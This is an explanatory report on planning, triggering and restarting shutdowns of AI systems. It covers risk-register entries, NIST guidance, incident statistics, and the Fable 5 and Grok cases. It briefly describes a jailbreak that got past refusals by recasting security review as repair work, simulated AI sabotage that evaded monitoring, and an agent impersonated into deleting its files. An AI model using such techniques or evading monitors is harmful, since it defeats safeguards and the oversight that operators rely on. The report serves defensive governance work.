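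People disagree about how close this is. CNAS says that versions of the technology already exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Barnett and colleagues rate controls at the level of a data centre as highly ready, meaning no technological hurdle remains, but give controls inside the chip their lowest rating, which is for ideas without working prototypes. Part of the disagreement is probably about which opponent the controls must stop. A lock that stops an ordinary customer from misusing a chip is much easier to build than one that withstands a government laboratory that owns the chip and can take it apart.

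Chips already sold without the mechanism would keep working, and smaller open-weight models can run on ordinary gaming hardware. Countries that make or buy advanced chips would also have to agree to build the controls into all of them, or a misuser could buy unrestricted ones. Barnett and colleagues list a related idea, models that can run only on particular hardware, which would make stolen weights much less useful. It has the same low rating and wouldn't help with open weights, which are meant to run anywhere.

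A chip licence is also an imprecise way to stop misuse, because it controls only whether the chip runs. A chip in a large data centre may be serving a payroll thief and several hospitals at once, and revoking its licence would cut off all of them. Hackers would target the authority that issues the licences, and HotHardware raises the possibility that a repressive government would use the licensing power to shut down projects it disliked.

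The length of the licence period is another trade-off, between stopping chips quickly and keeping them running if the authority fails. If licences last 30 days and the authority can only refuse to renew them, a chip runs for 15 days on average after the decision to stop it, which is too slow to stop an attack that takes an evening. With Nitzberg's one-minute signal, the chip stops almost at once, but a fault at the authority could then stop every chip that depends on it, including those used by hospitals and emergency services.

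## Making shutdown part of the risk management process

An emergency switch doesn't help if everyone near it waits for someone else to act. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, describes an accident at a subway station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders passed him without pressing the marked stop button. He died ten days later. An AI operator's staff have better reasons to hesitate than people near an escalator, where anyone can see the danger and nobody needs permission to press the button. The staff have to infer the danger from logs, and stopping the system may cut off thousands of customers.

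The operator can remove some of that hesitation by making the hard choices in advance and recording them in the risk register. For each serious scenario, the register then lists the trigger, the scope of the stop, the named person with authority to order it, the deadline, the fallback and the condition for restarting. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is about much larger dangers than fraud, recommends a similar plan covering what to stop, who can authorise the stop, how connected systems will respond, and which functions must continue by other means.

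### A complete entry for refund fraud

Suppose the travel company from the earlier examples lets its booking assistant issue refunds. On a typical day it issues 400 refunds, averaging $600, and about eight go to cards that customers have just added. Thieves who have stolen customers' passwords could cancel those customers' trips and have the assistant send the refunds to their own cards. The company's entry for this scenario might look like this, with invented figures.

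| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | Thieves use stolen accounts to get refunds from the agent |
| Owner | Head of fraud prevention |
| Trigger | Five refunds to new cards in an hour, or 20 in a day, if they exceed 4 percent of all refunds in that period; or two customers report refunds they never requested |
| Stop | Turn off the agent's refund tool for everyone, and hold refunds that haven't yet left the company |
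| Authority | The duty manager named on the rota, acting alone; her deputy if she doesn't answer within five minutes |
| Deadline | 15 minutes from the alert, after which the tool turns off automatically unless someone has shown that the alarm is false |
| Wider stop | The head of operations turns off the whole agent if the thieves move to another method, such as travel vouchers |
| Fallback | Staff process refunds by hand, and the agent tells customers to expect a delay |
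| People to inform | Affected customers, the card processor and the model's developer |
| Evidence to keep | Conversations, tool logs and refund records for the past 30 days |
| Restart | Cause repaired, stolen accounts secured and 300 test attacks defeated; head of fraud prevention approves; 5 percent of customers first |
| Drill | Every three months, including one at night each year |

The trigger has to detect fraud without often stopping honest refunds. If refunds to new cards came at random around the clock, three or more would fall in the same hour about 42 times a year, but five or more only about once in four years. The 4 percent condition is meant to prevent false alarms on days when a storm cancels flights and hundreds of honest customers want their money back. The daily limit is meant to catch thieves who stay just below the hourly one. They could still take 11 refunds a day, worth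 $6,600, without reaching either limit, so the company also counts customers' complaints.

A second source of warning matters because monitoring can miss a whole type of attack. According to Axios, Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Half escaped detection every time, and the monitoring reliably caught only eight. The tests simulated sabotage by an AI model rather than fraud by people, but a shutdown trigger for either depends on what the monitor detects.

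The deadline for deciding on a shutdown depends on how quickly the company is losing money. If thieves obtain 30 refunds an hour, they take $18,000 in that time, so 15 minutes of deliberation costs up to $4,500. If the fallback is to process refunds by hand, 400 refunds a day at six minutes each take 40 hours of work, so the company needs about six people who know how to process them.

The agent must also stop promising refunds it can no longer issue. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) describes how a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812 because its chatbot had misdescribed the airline's refund policy. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was legally separate from the company and responsible for its own actions.

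### MANAGE 2.4 and deployment corrections

The main official American basis for such entries is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published as voluntary guidance in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under item MANAGE 2.4, organisations should have the means to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and should assign responsibility for doing so.

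NIST's *Manage*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies the framework, lists five situations in which an AI system may need to be shut down. The system may have reached the end of its life, or its risks may exceed what the organisation tolerates. The organisation may be unable to reduce the risk, or the available fixes may not meet laws and standards. Monitoring may also reveal an approaching danger that nobody can fix in time. Excessive risk and approaching danger are the most useful conditions against misuse, because they can apply even when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, the travel company's agent is working as designed when it refunds a trip to a thief who has the right password.

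NIST suggests that organisations set thresholds for deactivation, regularly review their backup systems and work out how a stop would affect suppliers and customers. After a stop, they should preserve evidence, look for the root cause and apply criteria for putting the system back into use. The playbook contains no thresholds or deadlines, and each organisation decides who has the authority to stop a system. NIST is now updating the framework and will revise the playbook afterwards. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) includes MANAGE 2.4 among its minimum steps for developers of the largest models.

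*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, set out an early and more detailed plan. It argued that tests before launch would miss some catastrophic dangers and that users would later find ways to make a model more capable, so developers needed to prepare ways to restrict a model already in use. These "deployment corrections" included blocking users, limiting the number of requests, removing features, forbidding certain uses and shutting the model down.

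They adapted a four-stage process from cybersecurity:

1. **Preparation.** The developer works out the threats, sets triggers, assigns authority and agrees fallbacks with customers.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** Staff watch for the triggers, sort real incidents from false alarms and pass serious ones upwards.
3. **Execution.** The developer contains the harm, starts repairing the cause, informs the authorities and moves critical customers to their fallbacks.
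4. **Recovery and follow-up.** The developer tests the repair, decides whether to restore service, compensates customers where appropriate and revises its plans.

In one hypothetical case, criminals use a leaked model to write jailbreaks for a stronger hosted model faster than its developer can block them. The plan normally allows the developer to keep the service open to approved customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so the developer withdraws the model entirely. Before restoring access, the developer obtains a copy of the leaked model and uses it to train better defences.

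The framework covers only models that the developer controls access to. O'Brien and colleagues decline to recommend how a company should divide the authority to stop a model, although that is one of the hardest parts of the plan.

Later work has filled some of the gaps. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers AI systems that escape human control, but it distinguishes two kinds of response that are also useful against misuse. A circuit breaker is an automatic interruption, set up in advance and easy to reset, like a halt in stock trading. Escalation is a planned series of increasingly strong measures that people authorise one at a time, and Gruetzemacher recommends it against an opponent who adapts. Fraudsters act quickly and adapt, so the travel company has both an automatic stop for the refund tool and a wider stop that the head of operations can order.

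### When a stop is worth its cost

Triggers can't cover every case, and somebody has to choose them in the first place. A simple rule for both purposes is to stop when the expected harm averted exceeds the cost of stopping:

stop if *p* × *a* × *H* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the harm will happen if the system keeps running, *H* is the size of the harm, *a* is the share of it that a stop would avert, and *C* is the cost of stopping. Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which a stop is worthwhile:

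*p* = *C* / (*a* × *H*)

Suppose a developer learns of a jailbreak that might let criminals do $1 billion of damage. Stopping the model for two days would cost $5 million and avert 80 percent of the damage, or $800 million. The developer should therefore stop the model if the probability of the damage is above 5/800, or about 0.6 percent, even when the damage will almost certainly not happen.

That result is hard for an organisation to accept. At exactly the threshold, 159 of every 160 stops would prove unnecessary. Together the 160 stops would cost $800 million, which is what the one necessary stop would save. A manager whose bosses judge her by her false alarms will therefore stop the system far too rarely.

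Delay distorts the choice because *a*, the share of the damage a stop would avert, falls while people deliberate. Say the staff first put the probability at 1 percent, so a stop costing $5 million has an expected benefit of $8 million. They wait for better evidence, and by the next day the probability has risen to 2 percent. But the criminals already have what they need, and a stop would avert only 20 percent of the damage. Its expected benefit is now $4 million, less than its cost, even though the probability has doubled.

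A short precautionary pause, like the one for an unconfirmed jailbreak report, can avoid this trap. If the $5 million cost accrues evenly over two days, an hour's pause costs only about $104,000. The first hour probably costs more than that, because a stop interrupts work in progress.

Staff who are uncertain about *p* may also make the mistake of acting only on the likelier estimate. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that the report is nearly harmless, with a 0.1 percent probability of damage, but think there is a 10 percent chance that it is serious, with a 10 percent probability of damage. The average probability is 1.09 percent, well above the threshold, but if they act on the likelier view alone, they will leave the model running. They could also err the other way and shut the model down too readily. If someone persuades them that *H* is $100 billion, the threshold falls to about one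 in 16,000, and almost any rumour would justify a shutdown. The operator should demand some evidence for *H* as well as for *p*.

The last distortion comes from how costs are divided between the company and society. If the company bears the whole cost of stopping but expects to pay for only 2 percent of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, its threshold for stopping is 31 percent. At any probability between 0.6 and 31 percent, stopping would benefit society at the company's expense.

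A supplier may also avoid some of the costs of shutting down a system. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a legal guide from a British industry group, quotes Anthropic's standard terms, which exclude liability for customers' losses from a service suspension. This exclusion alone would make a supplier too ready to stop, but customers who lose service can complain and leave, while the people a future attack would hurt seldom know that they are at risk. The company is therefore probably under more pressure to keep the system running than to stop it.

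### How often anyone stops the system

Two recent studies suggest that most reported AI incidents end without the AI system being stopped. Perez examined 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and kept the 1,213 in which an AI system was central to the harm. In about 80 percent of them, he found no sign that the company, a cloud host, a court, a government agency or an automatic cut-off had stopped the system.

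He also asked what had prevented a stop. It was more common for nobody to have the technical or legal power to stop the system than for someone to have that power and not use it, so the escalator is not the typical case. The missing power was mostly legal or institutional for economic harms, including fraud, and mostly technical for agents. These explanations are less certain than the 80 percent figure. Two language models classified every incident independently, and they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent of cases before Perez's procedure resolved their differences.

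Popchanovska and colleagues looked at every kind of reported response. They collected 9,705 entries from three incident databases, each represented by one news article, and used a language model to extract what organisations had reportedly done. They classified 6,893 entries using a scheme of eight categories and 32 subcategories, which builds on the taxonomy that Saeri and colleagues derived from published frameworks. The four original categories cover governance, technical security, operational processes and transparency. The table shows the four they added, with the range across the three databases.

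| Added category | Examples | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions | Lawsuits, investigations, fines | 33.5–44.6% |
| Corrective and restrictive actions | Disabling a feature, withdrawing a service | 19.5–25.2% |
| Financial, economic and market controls | Compensation, removal from an app store | 12.6–15.8% |
| Avoidance and denial | Publicly rejecting responsibility | 3.3–4.4% |

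An entry can have several labels, so the shares don't add up to 100 percent. The most common subcategory was incident investigation, found in 30.1 to 42.8 percent of entries. So news reports mention investigations and legal action more often than restrictions on the system.

Even the figure for restrictions overstates how often companies shut something down. It includes OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT would remind users to take breaks, and it leaves out entries with no reported response. Counting those entries lowers the share with a restriction to between 14 and 18 percent of all 9,705 entries.

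The study records what news articles reported, not whether a company kept its promise or whether the measure worked. Journalists hear about lawsuits more readily than about quiet repairs, and companies that silently do nothing rarely make the news, so the study probably undercounts denial and avoidance. The labels also involve judgement, and two people who labelled the same 300 entries chose identical sets of labels for only 27 percent of them. Neither study separates deliberate misuse from accidents, and both draw on the AI Incident Database, so their broadly similar results do not independently confirm each other.

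### Why shutdowns come late

A developer that stops a model loses revenue at once and may lose customers for good. O'Brien and colleagues worry that a cautious company will bear these costs while a less cautious competitor takes its business. The problem grows as customers depend more on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a language model, after three days, before many businesses could build on either. A company that withdraws a model after two years may break thousands of other products, including some that hospitals use. The company may also have promised its customers a minimum level of service, so O'Brien and colleagues advise putting an emergency exception in the contract.

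False alarms add to the reluctance to shut down. Staff who have seen many of them tend to assume that the next alarm is false too. Managers also have an incentive to wait, because they must explain the visible loss from a needless shutdown but have nothing to explain if they wait and no harm follows.

Companies can deal with part of this problem by authorizing staff in advance to shut a model down. In Toyota's factories, any worker on the line can pull the Andon cord to pause production. Amazon adapted the idea so that customer-support staff can withdraw a product after reports of defects. O'Brien and colleagues imagine an AI company whose night team finds a serious problem at five in the morning, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader checks the written plan and shuts the model down without waking anyone for permission.

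The authority to order a shutdown is of little use if the person who holds it expects to be punished for using it. Perez borrows the term "liability sponge" for an employee who takes the blame for a system without really controlling it. A company can reduce this fear by promising in writing not to punish anyone who orders a shutdown in good faith under the plan, even if the alarm proves false.

The operator must also verify who is giving a shutdown order. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

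Starting with a partial shutdown makes an early decision easier because it costs less. In the $1 billion example, suppose that turning off one tool costs $500,000 and averts 60 percent of the damage. That is worthwhile at any probability above 0.08 percent. Stopping the whole model as well costs another $4.5 million and averts another $200 million in damage, which is worthwhile only above 2.25 percent. Between those two probabilities, only the tool should be turned off. This approach fails if nobody knows which part of the system the attackers are using. In that case, it is safer to shut down more than necessary and restore the unaffected parts as investigators rule them out.

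Drills show whether people can follow the plan. Perez notes that attention declines when someone watches a process that rarely needs intervention, as a duty manager does most nights. In a useful drill, organisers plant a realistic alert without warning the staff and time each step. Suppose the travel company does this at three in the morning. The alert takes 12 minutes to reach the duty manager because her phone is on silent, and she spends 25 minutes trying to reach her boss. She then turns off the refund tool in two minutes, but the night staff find that their passwords for the manual refund system have expired. At most, a technical test of the switch would have found the expired passwords.

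The automatic deadline exists for delays like this one, and it would have turned the tool off before she acted. The company should still find out why she felt she needed her boss's approval when the plan allowed her to act alone.

Independent review makes it harder for a company to excuse delays in shutting a system down. O'Brien and colleagues suggest bringing in auditors or even competitors after an incident, because competitors know the technology. The reviewers should also examine alerts that didn't lead to a shutdown, even if nothing bad happened afterward. Otherwise the company will learn only from false alarms and disasters, and there will be far more false alarms.

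Review doesn't change who pays for a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues mention that shipowners pool large losses in a mutual insurance club. AI developers could do the same, so that a company forced to withdraw a model would recover some of its losses. The club would need rules to keep careless developers from relying on careful ones to cover their losses.

### When the supplier's model disappears

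A deployer may lose access to its AI system without choosing to. In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models within hours of a government order. NEPIC's guide argues that this made such shutdowns foreseeable, and that British companies with legal duties to keep essential services running must now plan for them.

The first step is to find out how long each process can do without the model. NEPIC gives the example of an accountancy firm whose AI agent takes on new clients, enters them in the billing system and runs the legally required checks. The firm might tolerate losing the agent for a few days, but losing it for months could be disastrous. If the firm can manage without the agent for three days, a trained employee with a written procedure may be enough. A process that can't stop for even an hour needs a replacement that is already running, or perhaps shouldn't depend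 on AI at all.

NEPIC suggests arranging a second AI supplier, keeping older software or preparing a manual method. It also recommends older models where they are good enough, since governments and developers are more likely to stop the newest and most powerful ones. Running the model in a domestic data centre doesn't prevent a foreign supplier from turning it off remotely. Customers may recover some of the money they lose through better contract terms or insurance, although small customers seldom have the bargaining power to change a large supplier's terms.

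A second supplier offers less protection than it seems to if the same event can stop both. The two models may share a weakness, or one government may have power over both companies. Thousands of other customers may also switch to the second supplier at the same time and overload it. The deployer needs to test the replacement for misuse as well as quality, because instructions that made one model refuse suspicious refunds may not work on another. If the travel company switched to an untested model in a hurry, it could give the thieves the opportunity they are waiting for.

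Continuity plans also affect the developer's decision to shut down a system. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to authorise drastic measures if they know the disruption will be manageable. The decision rule supports this. If good fallbacks reduce the cost of stopping in the earlier example from $5 million to $1 million, the threshold for stopping falls from 0.6 percent to about 0.13 percent. A developer therefore has reason to help its customers prepare. O'Brien and colleagues would require fallbacks by contract for customers whose loss of service could endanger people, and would have the developer keep a list of such customers to contact first.

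### Evidence needed before a restart

After a shutdown, the pressure to restart begins immediately, because every hour offline costs money and the harm is no longer visible. Perez examined forty laws, standards and other instruments on AI and found none that fully sets out when a stopped system may resume. The operator should therefore write its own restart conditions before an emergency, when it is not under that pressure.

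The first condition for restarting the system is that the threat has gone. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment too early restores the situation that made containment necessary. In the refund case, the engineers could repair the agent perfectly while the thieves still held hundreds of customers' passwords. The company has to secure those accounts before it turns the tool back on.

Next, the operator must find out what the system did before the stop. Carlucci and colleagues propose a strict rule for a model that has caused losses while its abilities exceeded its safeguards. The company would audit everything the model did during that period, remedy any harm it found, and keep the model off until tests showed that the safeguards could handle the abilities the model had shown. For the travel company, this means checking every refund to a new card since the fraud began, including those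 made in numbers too small to set off the trigger, and repaying the victims.

The operator then needs evidence that the repair works. The 300 failed attacks in the travel company's entry would give 95 percent confidence that fewer than about one attempt in 100 succeeds, but only for the methods the testers used. O'Brien and colleagues recommend outside testers for this stage and an extremely high bar for any model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. The operator should also confirm that ordinary customers can still get refunds.

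A staged restart tests the repair against real thieves. If they return at their old rate of 30 refunds an hour and choose accounts at random, about 1.5 an hour will hit the 5 percent of customers who have the tool back. The company would then have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fraudulent refund within two hours. It must lower its trigger during this stage, because five fraudulent refunds an hour from 5 percent of customers is equivalent to 100 an hour from all of them. A trial with no fraud is weaker evidence if the thieves know about it, since they can wait for the full restart.

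Someone other than the people losing revenue should approve the restart. O'Brien and colleagues point to the trials of COVID-19 vaccines and treatments in 2020, several of which stopped after a participant fell ill. Either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial. Before it could resume, the board had to investigate and make a recommendation, which regulators then had to review. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. That process would be too slow for a travel company's refund tool, but it is sensible to let one person stop the system and require more people and more evidence to restart it.

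Some systems will never meet the conditions. NIST recommends taking them out of service permanently while preserving them for investigators. A company can make that decision easier by setting a date for it when it shuts the system down. Otherwise a temporary shutdown can last for months while customers wait for a tool that nobody knows how to make safe.

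## Two shutdowns in practice: Claude Fable 5 and Grok's image tools

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic turned off Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, for every user. The US government had ordered it to exclude foreign nationals after hearing of a jailbreak, although nobody had publicly shown that the jailbreak had harmed anyone. Five months earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had restricted its chatbot Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children, often publicly on the social network X. Both companies ran their models on a hosted service and could have stopped them at any time. Anthropic stopped almost everything within a day or so of the warning, while xAI spent at least two weeks restricting a single feature.

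### Fable 5's first four days

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, together with Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards for vetted partners. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government the date several times and heard no objection. But some officials were uneasy. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the launch. Officials had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic had then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China.

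That week, researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5's safeguards on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when the researchers presented the job as repair work. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the repairs. This account comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and received the unpublished paper on the tests from Anthropic. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seems to be the only outside expert who has read it.

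Amazon told Anthropic what it had found. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. By Friday morning, at least five other companies had also called senior officials.

The two sides give different accounts of Friday. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An official said the government had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. The presidential adviser David Sacks wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the jailbreak or to withdraw the model, and that the government then acted "reluctantly", according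 to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). In both accounts, Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and left the models on.

The Commerce Department's directive arrived at 5:21 pm. It required a licence before any foreign national, including those on Anthropic's own staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check nationality, so it cut off everyone. The programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The log he published in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) shows an answer just before 9:58 pm and an error at 9:59 advising him to use Opus 4.8 instead. He lost access four hours and 38 minutes after the directive and almost nine hours after the 1 pm call. Anthropic spent part of that time in further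 talks, so the delay doesn't measure how fast it can shut off access.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Weaker models, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new flaws in real code (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, 2026).

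This is good evidence that the demonstration was harmless, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak, because a test that Haiku 4.5 can pass is too easy to show what a stronger model might do. Finding out whether the jailbreak would release Fable 5's full skill would have required trying it on hard flaws that weaker models can't find. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published such a test. Two weeks after the suspension, CNAS still described the jailbreak's severity as contested.

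Officials had reason to worry even if the demonstration was harmless. Only Fable 5's safeguards prevented the public from using hacking skills that Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to release. The administration attributed the warning to a "highly credible trusted partner". Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so a false alarm could have cost it a great deal. Given that source and no quick way to learn how far the jailbreak reached, asking for a short pause was reasonable. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access, this would have never happened".

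The order that followed doesn't fit this concern well, because excluding foreign nationals would have left the jailbreak available to any American criminal. It fits better with the risk that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named in the directive. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited the risk of military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia obtaining the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the White House also suspected a group linked to China had already gained access to Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group or how the White House had learned of it, and Anthropic told him that officials never raised the matter when they discussed the jailbreak.

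Anthropic complied but objected to the government's standard. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that every developer's safeguards have narrow jailbreaks, so if one such jailbreak justified recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, almost no new model could stay on the market. This argument is strong against an indefinite recall but less convincing against a pause of a day or two for an outside check, because before such a check Anthropic was the main judge of a fault in its own product.

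Security researchers also complained that the order disarmed defenders. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter that had more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and nearly 150 by Tuesday. Among other things, the signatories wanted companies to get "appropriate time" to fix a problem before enforcement, Defense One (2026) reports. Moussouris argued that finding a flaw, repairing it and testing the repair is the everyday work of defence, and that blocking these tasks makes the model worse at defence. Attackers, meanwhile, can use foreign and open-weight models that US export controls don't cover.

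The evidence that the jailbreak was minor weakens this complaint. If Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can do everything in Amazon's report, defenders could also have used them for that work during the suspension. Defenders lost more on the harder tasks that only Fable 5 or Mythos 5 could do, but a successful jailbreak would also help an attacker most on those tasks. The vetted partners had the best grounds for complaint, because they lost Mythos 5 over a jailbreak of safeguards that Anthropic had already lifted for them.

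### The return

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off, so the version with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it. Anthropic could also apply the list, since it knows which organisation an account belongs to even when it doesn't know the user's nationality.

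The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day, after more than 18 days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered them extraordinarily strong. Amazon's red team had helped with the improvements, and its cloud division, AWS, endorsed the result in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*.

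Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that Fable 5 can still find the flaws in Amazon's report, because the classifier blocks the request but doesn't remove the model's ability. Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags, so outsiders can't weigh those extra flags against the 99 percent.

Moussouris had predicted this burden. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that it falls hardest on organisations that need AI's help most and will never qualify for Mythos. If Anthropic was right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, blocking it made hardly anyone safer, yet programmers faced more interruptions once the model returned. The classifier was worth those interruptions only if the technique could have done more than Amazon demonstrated.

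Nobody had written down the conditions for a restart beforehand. Lutnick's letter, as described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), records that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. These are continuing duties, and none sets a test that a repaired model must pass. Lutnick can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change, so the company's customers have little idea what would cause another suspension.

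### Grok's image tools

On X, users could ask Grok to edit a photograph so that the person in it wore a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture as a public reply. Most of these requests targeted women and girls. Grok had allowed such edits since 2025 without a jailbreak.

On 9 January 2026, xAI limited Grok's image generation to paying users. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after, the first countries to do so. On 14 January, California announced an investigation, and late that day X published wider restrictions. Earlier, when journalists first asked about the problem, they received only the reply "legacy media lies", according to the Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026).

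The table sets out the restrictions in the 14 January announcement, mainly as an AFP report in Channels TV (2026) quotes them.

| Restriction | Where it applied | What it left available |
|---|---|---|
| Only paying subscribers could create or edit images | The Grok account on X | The image tools, for anyone who paid |
| No editing of real people into revealing clothing | The Grok account on X, for all users | Grok outside X |
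| No images of people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing | Grok and X, in places where such images are illegal | The same images everywhere else |

Reports differ on where the editing ban applied. X's statement, as AFP quotes it, puts no geographical limit on the ban, but the Associated Press reported that it applied only where such edits are illegal. The day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports suggesting that people could still make the edits. According to TechCentral.ie, Musk defended Grok's setting for adult content, saying it allowed only upper-body nudity, in line with American R-rated films.

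A payment requirement may deter some people, but the pictures that subscribers make are just as harmful. The regional block depends on where the person making the picture is, so a woman whose country bans such images gets little protection from a man in a country that allows them. He can still post the picture where people she knows will see it.

### What separates the two cases

| | Claude Fable 5 | Grok's image tools |
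|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Report of one jailbreak, with no publicly known victim | Public harm to many people, then national blocks and an investigation |
| Scope | Two whole models, for every user | One kind of image, with limits by payment and place |
| Time to stop | About a day from Amazon's warning to officials; 4 hours 38 minutes from the order | At least nine days to the first limit and 14 to the wider ones |
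| Collateral cost | All legitimate use, for two weeks or more | Image tools for free users; the whole chatbot in Indonesia and Malaysia |
| Fallback | Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models | None on X for free users; subscribers kept other kinds of editing |
| Restart condition | Negotiated during the suspension | None, as X presented the limits as lasting |

The times for Grok start on the last day of 2025, the latest date the harm could have begun, so the true figures are probably longer. The time for Fable 5 starts with a warning, because nobody has established that any harm occurred. These figures don't show that government orders produce faster shutdowns, because governments also put pressure on xAI, and the cases differ in the kind of harm, the company and the legal powers involved. In both cases, most of the measurable delay came before anyone used the switch, while people argued about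 whether there was a serious problem.

The scope of the restrictions also had little to do with how the harm would happen. Fable 5's suspected weakness involved certain requests about code, but the order restricted access by nationality. Before the order arrived, Anthropic could have sent all coding work to Opus 4.8 for a few days and kept Fable 5 running for everything else. This would have annoyed programmers, and officials might still have refused the offer. xAI could have turned off all editing of photographs of people until testers could no longer get the tool to produce a sexualised picture. That would have blocked some harmless edits, such as removing a stranger from the background, but this loss seems small compared with the harm to the people in the pictures.

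In both cases the operator passed up a partial shutdown, and a government then imposed a broader one. Indonesia and Malaysia could not switch off one feature of a foreign company's chatbot, so they blocked all of it. The Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who may receive a product, and whether the law allows this for a hosted model is in dispute. Two cases can't prove that an early partial shutdown would have prevented the broader ones, but they give an operator a commercial reason to consider one, since it can usually stop a single feature more precisely than any government can.

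The broader stops also hurt people who had no part in the dispute. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable 5 when it was shut off (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). They could switch to Opus 4.8 immediately, which limited the damage for tasks the older model could handle. Some European politicians concluded that their countries shouldn't depend on models that a foreign government can turn off.

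Outsiders could check the Fable 5 shutdown far more easily than the block on Grok's image edits. Willison's script showed, to within about a minute, when his access to Fable 5 ended. X announced that it had blocked the edits while people were reportedly still making them. A model that is off returns an error to every request, but a filter may stop one wording and miss another. xAI therefore needed testers outside the team that built the filter to try many versions of the forbidden request before it told the public that the edits had stopped.

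## Government powers to order a shutdown

Governments intervened in both the Fable 5 and Grok cases, but none used a law written for stopping an AI model. The US government used export controls against Fable 5, while Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok entirely. American and British legislators have since proposed powers designed specifically for stopping AI models.

These proposals would let a government, rather than the company, decide when to shut a system down. Two milder kinds of rule leave that decision with the company. Some laws require it to plan for misuse and keep a working shutdown switch. Others require it to report an incident, usually after the harm has started. The table shows which rules were in force in early December 2026.

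| Instrument | Kind of rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Planning and ability to stop | Law, but these duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Planning, reporting and orders | Duties in force since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Planning and reporting | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Planning and reporting | In force since January 2026 |
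| California's executive order N-9-26 | Expert work on new measures | Issued in September 2026 |
| US export controls | Orders | In force; the Commerce Department withdrew its June order against Anthropic |
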